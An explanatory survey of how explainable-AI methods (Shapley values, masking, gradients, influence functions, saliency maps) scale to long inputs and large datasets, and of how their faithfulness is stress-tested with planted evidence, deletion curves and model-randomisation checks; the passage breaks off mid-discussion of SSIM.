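# Whether explanation methods scale to long inputs and large datasets, and how they are stress-tested

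## What explanation methods compute and what grows with scale

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show why a trained model gave a particular output. Modern models compute with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading them. An explanation method produces something smaller that a person can inspect, such as a score for each word of a text, a heat map over an image, or a list of the training examples that mattered most. Part of the demand for explanations is legal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data-protection law and the notices that American lenders must give to people they turn down. Explanations also have practical uses, such as finding faults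 in a model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that recognises horses by a copyright watermark common in horse photographs, a fault that a heat map makes obvious.

Researchers built and tested most of these methods on single sentences, small images and modest training sets. Language models now process whole documents, write answers many paragraphs long, and learn from training sets too large to search by hand. Whether a method stays accurate and practical to run at this scale depends a good deal on what it computes.

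### One film review, three explanations

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labeled by sentiment, includes "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which is labeled negative. Suppose a classifier also labels it negative, and someone asks why.

A masking method hides parts of the input, reruns the model and compares the outputs. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from a recurrent neural network's input and recorded the relative change in its loss (the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability). In one sentence, "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning that the loss fell by about nine-tenths without the word, so "revelatory" had been pulling the network away from the right answer. Erasing "flat" from the same sentence would probably raise the loss.

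A gradient method scores each word using the rate at which the model's loss would change if the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, moved slightly. The method multiplies that rate by the embedding and flips the sign to get the score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied this method to BERT, a widely used language model, after training it as a sentiment classifier on 10,000 examples from the same collection. Computing all the scores takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) and one backward pass (the gradient calculation from output to input). Like masking, this gives one signed number per word, but it measures the effect of a small change to the embedding rather than of removing the word, so the two methods can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

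Both of these are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Training data attribution instead scores training examples. For the Michelle Williams sentence, it would return a ranked list of other reviews, perhaps with several near the top that praise one actor in a dull film. Han and colleagues computed their scores with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a training example had slightly more or less weight. A positive score means that removing the example from the training set should lower the classifier's confidence in its answer.

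How closely the two kinds of explanation agree can depend on the task. In Han and colleagues' sentiment task, training examples containing the test sentence's highest-scored word also tended to have high influence. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the trend reversed. A word-level heat map is poorly suited to such a task because the answer depends on how phrases in the two sentences relate, not on any single word.

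### The Shapley value

Hiding one word at a time has a similar weakness, since words work in combination. The standard fix comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's fair pay is the average rise in profit when that employee joins, taken with suitable weights over every possible group of the others. When this method is applied to a model, the profit is the model's output and the employees are source units, the pieces of input that each receive one score. Source units can be tokens (words or parts of words), sentences, passages, or patches of an image.

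Write N for the set of all n source units and v(S) for the output when only the units in S are visible. The Shapley value of unit i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change from adding unit i to the group S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the units in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sum is therefore the average effect of adding unit i over all orderings.

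Take the two-word review "not bad", and suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive": 0.50 with both words hidden, 0.40 with only "not" visible, 0.10 with only "bad" visible, and 0.70 for the full text. With two units each fraction equals one half, so

- "not": ½(0.40 − 0.50) + ½(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.25
- "bad": ½(0.10 − 0.50) + ½(0.70 − 0.40) = −0.05

The scores add up to 0.20, the difference between the empty review (0.50) and the full one (0.70). Hiding one word at a time gives 0.60 for "not" and 0.30 for "bad". These add up to 0.90, far more than the change they are meant to explain, and the positive value for "bad" marks it as praise.

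*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the popular SHAP method. It shows that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of per-unit scores, only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. The first is the adding-up property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The second is missingness, which means that a unit absent from the input scores zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not drop.

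This is a strong result, but it takes v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem leaves open how to represent an absent feature. Chen and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. If "absent" means "set to zero", a man's gender scores 0 when male is coded as 0, but −10 when male is coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Text has the same problem. Someone can hide the word "not" by deleting it, blanking it out or replacing it with another word, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

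### Four sizes

Four quantities determine how much compute an explanation takes: the number of source units n in the input, the number of tokens M in the answer (if the model generates text rather than only a label), the number of training examples D, and the number of model parameters p. Every forward or backward pass takes more compute as p rises and the text gets longer. The methods differ in how many passes they need.

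| Method | Work for one explanation | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one unit at a time | n + 1 forward passes | n |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes | n |
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass; M backward passes if each answer token gets its own explanation | n, or n × M |
| Influence functions | a gradient of p numbers for each of D training examples, plus an approximate correction for how the parameters interact | D |

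For the nine-word Michelle Williams sentence, masking one word at a time takes 10 forward passes, while exact Shapley values take 512. When the output is a generated answer of M tokens, masking still takes only one forward pass per masked copy, because the tester can hold the answer fixed and read off the probabilities of all M tokens at once. However, the table of scores grows to n × M.

Training data attribution becomes slow when D, the number of training examples, is large. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for a single test sentence, even after freezing eight of BERT's twelve layers to reduce computation. If the time rose in proportion to D, scoring a billion examples for one sentence would take nearly two years.

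### Three ways to fail

An explanation method can fail at scale because it takes too much computation, because its scores are wrong, or because its output is too long for a person to use. People often call all three problems "scalability", but fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Computing exact Shapley values takes a forward pass for every possible mask, meaning every choice of which words to hide. At a thousandth of a second per pass, a 20-word text takes about 17 minutes and a 40-word text about 35 years, so in practice everyone samples. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) timed SHAP alongside LIME, which fits a surrogate model (a simple, usually linear, approximation of the large model near one input) to the outputs for many altered copies of a text. With 256 altered copies per explanation, a short sentence took 5.67 seconds on their smaller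 classifiers. Their own method, PLEX, needs no altered copies at explanation time and took 0.52 seconds. They write that the computation LIME and SHAP require grows exponentially with sentence length. This is true of exact Shapley values, because the number of possible masks grows exponentially, but it does not follow for the sampled versions. If the number of copies stays fixed, total time grows only as fast as the time per pass. Accuracy suffers instead, because the same few thousand samples cover a vanishing share of the possible masks as the text gets longer.

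Scores can also be wrong when they take little compute to produce. Suppose a long report states the deciding fact on page 2 and repeats it on page 40. If either passage is hidden, the model still answers correctly from the other, so masking one passage at a time gives both a score of zero, even though they are the only two that matter. Shapley values would split the credit equally between them. Long documents repeat themselves more than single sentences do, which is one reason good results on short texts may not carry over. Direct evidence on long texts is often missing, even for new methods. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which uses a language model to write fluent altered copies for LIME, tested only short texts and lists its behaviour on longer ones as unexplored.

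Explanations of long inputs can be too long to use. A 5,000-token contract yields 5,000 scores, and a 500-token answer about that contract yields 2.5 million if each answer token gets its own explanation. Explanations of a model's inner workings become unwieldy with much shorter inputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in March 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the internal circuits its method traced, even for prompts of tens of words.

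Controlled user studies show the same pattern, with smaller numbers. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), longer explanations added around 10 seconds to people's response times and new concepts added around 20, though the effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of two subject areas. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) found that annotation time rose with text length in all three experiments. Ten seconds is a short delay, and neither result shows when a person gives up.

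### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for judging whether a score is wrong, which researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A highlight on "flat" is plausible for the Michelle Williams review whatever the classifier did. If the classifier relied on "but", the faithful explanation highlights "but", even though that looks rather odd.

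Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but false, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could spot bad outputs by the strange highlights, yet none of the highlights would reflect what the model used. They therefore reject both human ratings and user performance as evidence of faithfulness.

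They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it must lose information, and someone can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough. Faithfulness should also be measured separately for long inputs, because a good score on thirty-word reviews doesn't establish that a method is faithful on a thirty-page contract.

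### Two meanings of "stress test"

Some XAI papers use "stress test" to mean a specific check of faithfulness, more precisely called a deletion test. Rahulamathavan and colleagues remove the one to four words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. A steep fall counts in the explanation's favour. Jacovi and Goldberg use "stress test" for the same kind of check. The texts in the PLEX experiments averaged between 22 and 40 words, so passing the test there is very little evidence that a method works on long inputs.

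In the broader, engineering sense, a stress test increases size or difficulty until something breaks. *LIME-LLM* comes close to this meaning when it concedes that an evaluation on 150 examples is not a large-scale stress test. From here on, "stress test" has this broader meaning, and "deletion test" refers to the narrower check.

### How surveys describe the problem

Surveys of the field agree that scale is still an unsolved problem, though they tend to describe it loosely. Longo and colleagues (2023) included generative models among 27 open problems because their size strains existing methods, both in computation and in extracting what a model has learned. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that token-level and layer-level explanations often become impractical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters when time or computing power is limited. *Addressing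 Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) singles out masking methods such as SHAP and calls the balance between accuracy and efficiency an open challenge.

In all three, mainly the model size p grows, which is only part of the difficulty. A larger p increases the compute per pass for every method, while a larger n multiplies the number of passes only for some methods, and a larger D matters mainly for training data attribution. Work on long inputs has begun to make finer distinctions. For example, *Focus-LIME* (2026), a version of LIME for long-context language models, treats fidelity to the model and the resources needed to query it as separate demands, and aims to improve fidelity without increasing those resources.

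## How stress tests for text explanations are built

Testers have no known correct answer against which to check the explanation of a real prediction. If a classifier labels a review negative and a heat map highlights "flat", a tester has no list of the words the classifier used, because the explanation method is supposed to supply that list. Users of these methods have the same problem. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 15 named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a challenge. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

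One shortcut for testing a new method is to compare it with an older one. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report about 92% agreement between PLEX and two older methods, LIME and SHAP. However, they trained PLEX on LIME and SHAP scores, so the agreement mostly shows that PLEX learned to reproduce those scores, including any errors in LIME's.

Testers can plant evidence in the input, so that they know where a correct explanation should point. They can also run a deletion test, which removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. Both designs work on long inputs, but their scores also shift with length for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

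### Planted evidence

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built test texts that need no human labelling. They split newsgroup posts on 20 topics into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. They did the same separately with Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. A classifier then labelled each hybrid document, and they discarded those whose predicted label matched none of the ten sentences' original labels. This removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the Yelp ones. If the classifier predicts "Middle East politics", the word that the explanation method scores highest should come from a post on that topic. The method's accuracy is the share of documents in which the highest-scored word comes from a text with the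 predicted label.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. A randomly chosen word scored a hit 66% to 70% of the time on Yelp but only 19% to 22% on the newsgroups. Yelp has two labels, so most of a hybrid document usually comes from reviews with the predicted label. One gradient method reached 61% on a Yelp classifier, below the 69% expected by chance. The labels are also imperfect, since a positive review can contain a negative sentence. For this reason Poerner and colleagues trust the accuracies for comparing methods but not as absolute figures.

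The second test uses verb agreement, where the evidence can lie far from the prediction. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", a model can predict the plural verb from "keys", so "keys" should get the highest score even though "cabinet" is nearer. The best method on the hybrid documents was a version of LIME that samples stretches of one to six words. On the verb test it found the subject only 62% to 67% of the time, about as often as a rule that always picks the word just before the verb. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time, found the subject 86% to 91% of the time. A method that does very well on texts with local evidence can therefore fail when the evidence is in distant words.

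*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on texts longer than ten sentences, using two task types from RULER. Hsieh and colleagues published this benchmark in 2024 to measure how much context a language model can really use.

The first task type is the needle in a haystack. The tester inserts a sentence such as "The code for the blue door is 4417" into a long filler text and asks the model for the code. The inserted sentence is the evidence. A random number is hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from that sentence. The second task type, variable tracking, scatters a chain of assignments through the filler, for example A = 5312, then B = A, then C = B. To find the value of C, the model must follow the chain back through two hops. All the assignments in the chain count as evidence.

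The tester can vary three things separately in these tasks:

- **Length.** Add filler and leave the needles and the question alone.
- **Number of needles.** Ask for two, four or eight codes, or store two, four or eight values under one name and ask for all of them.
- **Number of reasoning steps.** Lengthen the chain of assignments. The tester can also add parallel chains as distractors.

Stress tests do not always change one factor at a time. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of two, four, six and ten hops, but its two-hop texts contain three parallel chains and the others contain only one, so going from two hops to four also removes the distractors. Pan and colleagues break down their main accuracy results by needles and hops. When they varied only input length, from 10 to 5,000 tokens with a 100-token output, they measured time and memory.

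False statements are also useful as needles. If a tester inserts "The capital of Australia is Perth" and the model answers "Perth", the inserted sentence is very probably the cause. If the sentence were true, the model might ignore it and answer from memory, and an explanation that left it out would be correct. The test works only when the model gives the false answer.

A smaller version of the same idea changes only one word. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) take an unfinished sentence about a "loving" grandmother who "also tends to be" something, and replace "loving" with "strict". If the predicted next word changes, the swapped word was decisive, and the explanation should give it a high score. They want linguists to help choose the words, since a swap can also alter the grammar or tone of the whole sentence.

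Testers who plant a sentence in a long text, such as one giving the code for a blue door, usually count all its tokens as evidence, including "The" and "is", although the model may need only "blue" and "4417". A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore miss some of the tokens labelled as evidence. A door code in an unrelated essay also stands out more than a key clause in a contract, so success on planted sentences probably overstates how well a method works on real documents.

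### One deletion curve, worked through

A deletion test masks words in order from the highest explanation score to the lowest, and reruns the classifier after each one. It needs no planted text. Suppose a classifier gives the ten-word review "The food was cold and our waiter was very rude" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and an explanation scores "rude" at 0.50, "cold" at 0.30, "very" at 0.12, "waiter" at 0.08 and everything else at zero. The tester masks "rude" first, then "cold", and so on down the list.

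| Words masked | Latest word | Probability of "negative" | Fall from 0.90 | Rescaled output | Share of scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | rude | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | cold | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | very | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | waiter | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | the rest | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall. If f(x) is the output for the full text and f(x₋ₖ) the output after masking the k highest-scored units, then for K steps

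$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-k})\bigr]$$

Here it equals (0.16 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 7 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.368. A higher value is better because a good ranking produces large drops early.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed from one cut instead of the whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's output after the top-ranked words are removed. For the top two words it is 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the classifier is given only those words. If each word has the same effect whichever others are present, "cold" and "rude" alone give 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Lower is better, since a small fall means the chosen words nearly reproduce the output by themselves.

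RISE, a score named after a 2018 paper on image explanations, measures the area under the curve. In Liang and colleagues' version, the tester first rescales the output so that the full text scores 1 and the fully masked text 0. For the review, the area is 0.13, and lower is better. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also takes into account the sizes of the explanation's scores. At each step, it adds the gap between the last two columns of the table to the rescaled output. After masking "rude", for example, the output is at 0.6 but only 0.50 of the scores remain, so MAS adds 0.1. These additions raise the area to about 0.15. If the explanation had scored "rude" at 0.65 and "cold" at 0.15, RISE would not change, because the order is the same, but MAS would worsen to about 0.17.

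For generated answers, Liang and colleagues apply the test to the log-probability of the whole stored response. They mask the input in 20 steps, which gives 21 readings. If the log-probability rises after a further deletion, they keep the earlier, lower reading. The resulting curve never rises, so it hides any recovery from removing words that made the answer less likely.

The tester can also run the process in reverse, called insertion, by starting from a fully masked input and restoring the highest-scored units first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, reports RISE and MAS in both directions. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion. The two directions can disagree when the input repeats evidence, because restoring one copy may bring the answer back even though deleting one copy changes nothing.

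### The trouble with masked text

When deleting words lowers a model's output, the cause may be the loss of evidence, which is what deletion tests are meant to measure, or the unnaturalness of the remaining text. A classifier trained on fluent reviews has probably never seen "The food was and our waiter was very", and its output for such a fragment may reveal little about how it processed the original. Poerner and colleagues made this objection to word deletion in 2018. Amara and colleagues add that changing the number or position of tokens can alter an explanation independently of any effect through the model's prediction.

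Liang and colleagues replace each masked token with the marker that normally ends a text, so every remaining token keeps its position. The input is still unnatural, though, because a document made up mostly of end markers is nothing like normal writing.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing explanation methods, uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding. It cites earlier work that found that removing tokens entirely gives inaccurate faithfulness measurements. Tokens with higher scores keep more of their embedding under soft sufficiency and lose more of it under soft comprehensiveness. This change is less abrupt than deletion, but the model was not trained on partly blank embeddings either.

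Another defence is that every explanation method is tested on the same strange texts, so their ranking may still be right. I find this only partly convincing as an argument for any one test, because some methods use the same mask as the test.

Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, divides up the difference between the original text and a version filled with end markers. Their deletion test masks text with the same markers, which gives DeltaTrace an advantage over methods that represent missing text in other ways. Planted evidence is a useful second check, and DeltaTrace also had the highest recall on all ten RULER tasks.

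The most complete solution to the problems with masking is to avoid it. Poerner and colleagues use hybrid documents that contain only whole sentences, though each document as a whole makes no sense. Their verb test leaves the input unchanged. Such tests require the tester to know where the evidence is, which limits them to artificial or very regular tasks.

### How length distorts the scores

Recall at a budget is the share of known evidence that appears in a fixed top fraction of the ranking. Pan and colleagues use the top 10% of tokens. In a 1,000-token text with 200 tokens of evidence, that budget allows 100 selections, so even a perfect ranking finds only half the evidence. In general, if the budget is a fraction b of the text and the evidence fills a fraction e,

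$$\text{highest possible recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{b}{e}\right)$$

If an explanation can select 10% of the tokens (b) and the evidence makes up 20% (e), it can recover at most 50% of the evidence. Adding needles or hops raises e and lowers this ceiling, so a falling score may reflect the budget rather than the explanation. Adding filler lowers e and raises the ceiling. If the 200 tokens of evidence are in a 10,000-token text, the same 10% budget allows 1,000 selections, and a ranking can put 800 irrelevant tokens first and still get a perfect score.

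Liang and colleagues widened the budget as their chains grew, from 10% for two and four hops to 20% for six and 30% for ten. This raises the ceiling but makes the scores hard to compare. All seven methods they tested had higher recall with six hops than with four, even though the longer chain should be harder to trace. At four hops, the best four methods all scored between 68% and 71%, which looks very much like a ceiling. Pan and colleagues kept the budget at 10%, and recall for their method, FlashTrace, fell from 76% at four hops to 51% at ten. With Liang and colleagues' wider budgets, it rose from 68% to 83%. The two teams' settings also differ in other ways, but the budget alone could reverse the apparent effect of longer reasoning.

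Deletion curves become coarser as texts get longer. With 20 steps, each step masks 50 tokens of a 1,000-token text and 500 tokens of a 10,000-token text. If the evidence is 30 tokens long, a method that ranks it first and one that ranks it just inside the top 500 get the same curve on the longer text. The lowest possible RISE score with 20 steps is 0.025, assuming the area is calculated with the usual trapezoid rule. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, DeltaTrace averaged 0.0275 and FlashTrace 0.0331. These scores are so close to the minimum that there is little room to tell good methods apart.

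The highest possible AOPC depends on the text and the model. Suppose a report has ten passages, only one of which contains the deciding fact, and a model's output falls from 0.90 to 0.50 without it. A perfect ranking removes that passage first and gets an AOPC of 0.40. If five of the passages state the fact and any one of them is enough, the output stays at 0.90 until all five are removed, so the best possible AOPC is 0.24. The explanation is equally good in both cases, but repetition, which is common in long documents, lowers its score by 40% in this example.

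Edin and colleagues proposed a correction in *Normalized AOPC* (2024). For each input and model, they find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could get, and report where the explanation falls between them:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

In the ten-word review, the best order masks "cold" before "rude" and scores 0.376, while the worst scores 0.064. When scores are rescaled so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1, the explanation's 0.368 becomes 0.97. Both perfect rankings of the ten-passage report become 1. Edin and colleagues showed that this correction can radically change comparisons between models. The rescaling in RISE is weaker because it fixes only the two ends of the curve and ignores how quickly the best ranking could lower the output.

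The two limits are harder to find in longer texts. A tester can try all 1,024 possible masks of a ten-word text. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only a few promising orders at each step. This search may miss the true limits, so the correction is least certain on long inputs, which need it most.

Testers sometimes change the explanation method for long texts. RULER texts can reach 32,000 tokens, and masking them one token at a time would take tens of thousands of forward passes for each explanation. Pan and colleagues therefore ran the masking methods on whole sentences and gave every token in a sentence the same score. This was a reasonable choice because it cut the running time by a factor of roughly 20 to 50, but the results are for a coarser version of those methods than people use on short texts.

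### Evidence marked by people

Because real documents have no planted answers, some benchmarks use evidence marked by people. ERASER, introduced by DeYoung and colleagues, collects several such datasets, some with long documents such as articles about clinical trials. Its film-review collection has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, with the phrases that justify each label marked by hand. A tester can then measure the overlap between the marked phrases and the explanation's highest-scored words.

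This overlap measures plausibility, because annotators mark what would persuade a reader. In the newsgroup posts, Poerner and colleagues found that the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of that topic. One explanation method highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it. Scoring the method against the annotator counts this as an error, even though the classifier may have relied on the name.

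Methods can also rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness for the same texts. When Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on the film reviews, SHAP agreed best with the human marks, but DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a blank input. In long documents, an annotator who has found two convincing passages may stop reading closely and leave a third unmarked. If the model used that third passage, an explanation that correctly highlights it is counted as wrong.

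### Long reviews and short tweets

Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, compared five families of methods on long texts (IMDB film reviews) and short ones (tweets), both with sentiment labels. They tested LIME, SHAP and LRP, along with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and attention visualisation, which shows how strongly tokens draw on one another. They used five language models, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion.

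The explanation methods were scored on four measures. Agreement is how closely each method's ranking matches the words that three machine-learning experts marked in 100 texts from each dataset. Robustness is how much the scores change after a small edit to the text, so lower is better. Consistency is whether copies of a model with similar attention patterns also get similar explanations. Contrastivity is how much the explanations for opposing labels differ. The table gives averages over the five models, with tweets first and reviews second.

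| Method | Agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.005 / 0.007 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.084 / 0.114 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.581 / 0.679 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.286 / 0.340 | 0.80 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.53 |
| Attention visualisation | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.003 / 0.005 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.10 |

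The SHAP consistency figure for tweets uses 0.9324 in place of one published value, 0.09324, which appears to be a misprint. Mersha and colleagues also combine the four measures into a single score. The separate measures are safer to use, because the combined SHAP scores for tweets do not match them and, for four of the five models, are identical to the scores for reviews.

On reviews, LIME agreed more with the experts and the other four methods agreed less, with LRP's agreement falling the most. All five methods were slightly less stable, but all were more consistent except attention visualisation, which already had the maximum consistency score. That score is not very informative, because the consistency measure compares explanations with attention patterns, and this method's explanations are attention patterns.

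Text length and dataset vary together in this comparison, so it can't establish whether length hurts most methods and helps LIME. Tweets and reviews also differ in vocabulary and style, and the tweets have three possible labels while the reviews have two. Mersha and colleagues trained the models separately on each dataset, so the classifiers being explained differ too.

The agreement measure may also favour longer texts. For each text, it adds up the precision at every rank where the method's word matches a human-marked one, then divides by the number of words the method returned. If a method returns ten words, the highest possible score is 0.30 when the experts marked only three words and 1 when they marked ten or more. A review gives experts more words to mark, so LIME's higher score there could come partly from how the score is calculated. Agreement with experts measures plausibility,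 so these differences don't show that any method became more or less faithful.

### A sound test of length

To isolate the effect of length, a tester should keep the question and the evidence fixed and add only filler. For example, a tester could place the same 50 tokens of evidence in texts of 500 to 32,000 tokens. If the explanation selects the top-ranked 10% of tokens, a random ranking has an expected recall of 10% at every length, but the number of tokens a person must read grows from 50 to 3,200. If the explanation always selects 100 tokens, twice the evidence, perfect recall remains possible at every length and the amount of reading stays constant.

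| Text length | Tokens selected at 10% | Random recall at 10% | Random recall with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 5% |
| 8,000 | 800 | 10% | 1.25% |
| 32,000 | 3,200 | 10% | 0.3% |

The filler must not contain the answer. The tester can check this by running the model on the filler alone. The evidence should appear near the beginning, middle and end in different copies, because a model may use the same sentence differently depending on its position. Several kinds of filler are also worth trying, since an unrelated essay is easier to ignore than text that resembles the evidence.

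The model may behave differently as the text grows. At each length, the tester should record the probability the model gives to the same answer with and without the evidence. If removing the evidence lowers that probability by 0.60 in the short text but only 0.10 in the long one, the model relies on the evidence less in the long text, and a faithful explanation should give it a lower score there. Without this check, the tester could mistake a real change in the model's behavior for a failure of the explanation.

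The source units should stay the same too. If scoring anything smaller than a sentence takes too much compute at 32,000 tokens, the tester should also score sentences at 500 tokens. Deletion steps should remove fixed numbers of tokens, starting small, such as 10, 25, 50 and 100, so that the curve for a ranking that puts the evidence first still differs from the curve for one that puts it five-hundredth. The tester should add needles, lengthen chains and repeat evidence in separate runs at a fixed input length, changing only one of these at a time.

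## How stress tests for image explanations are built

An explanation of an image classifier is usually a saliency map, a picture the same shape as the input in which colour or brightness shows the score the explanation gives each pixel. For a photograph of a junco, a small grey bird, the map might highlight the head and beak. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's score for "junco" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

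Deletion tests work on images much as they do on text, but they mask pixels or patches instead of words. Images bring an extra danger because a saliency map can look right without depending on the classifier at all. An edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, can draw a neat outline of a bird. Someone who sees that outline with the label "junco" will easily mistake it for the classifier's reason for choosing the label. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with edge maps and found that some methods' output looked strikingly similar to the edge maps.

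### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that an edge detector can't pass. The tester makes an explanation map for a picture using the trained classifier, replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the trained network learned. In the main version, the tester randomises the output layer first and works down through the network, comparing maps at each stage.

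They ran this test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. The gradient maps changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at many points on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, also failed.

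In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop after randomising only the last layer. The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank image. For a white digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the network does, so even a random network produces a map shaped like the digit.

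A second version of the test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The tester shuffles the labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where explanations that stay the same can't have shown anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis. This version needs an extra training run, and *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it "extremely time-consuming" because networks are slow to learn random labels. Randomising the weights needs no training, so it remains practical for large models and large images.

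However, a good method can fail the weight test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a digit image contains nothing except the digit. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights it, so the two maps match even if the method works perfectly. To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Guided Backprop's maps for this network clearly differed from its maps for a random one. Guided Backprop therefore does depend on the model, and its earlier failure came at least partly from the choice of task.

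Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can also pass. Testers often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For a small window of two maps A and B, it multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by a second factor that compares their patterns:

$$\text{pattern factor} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

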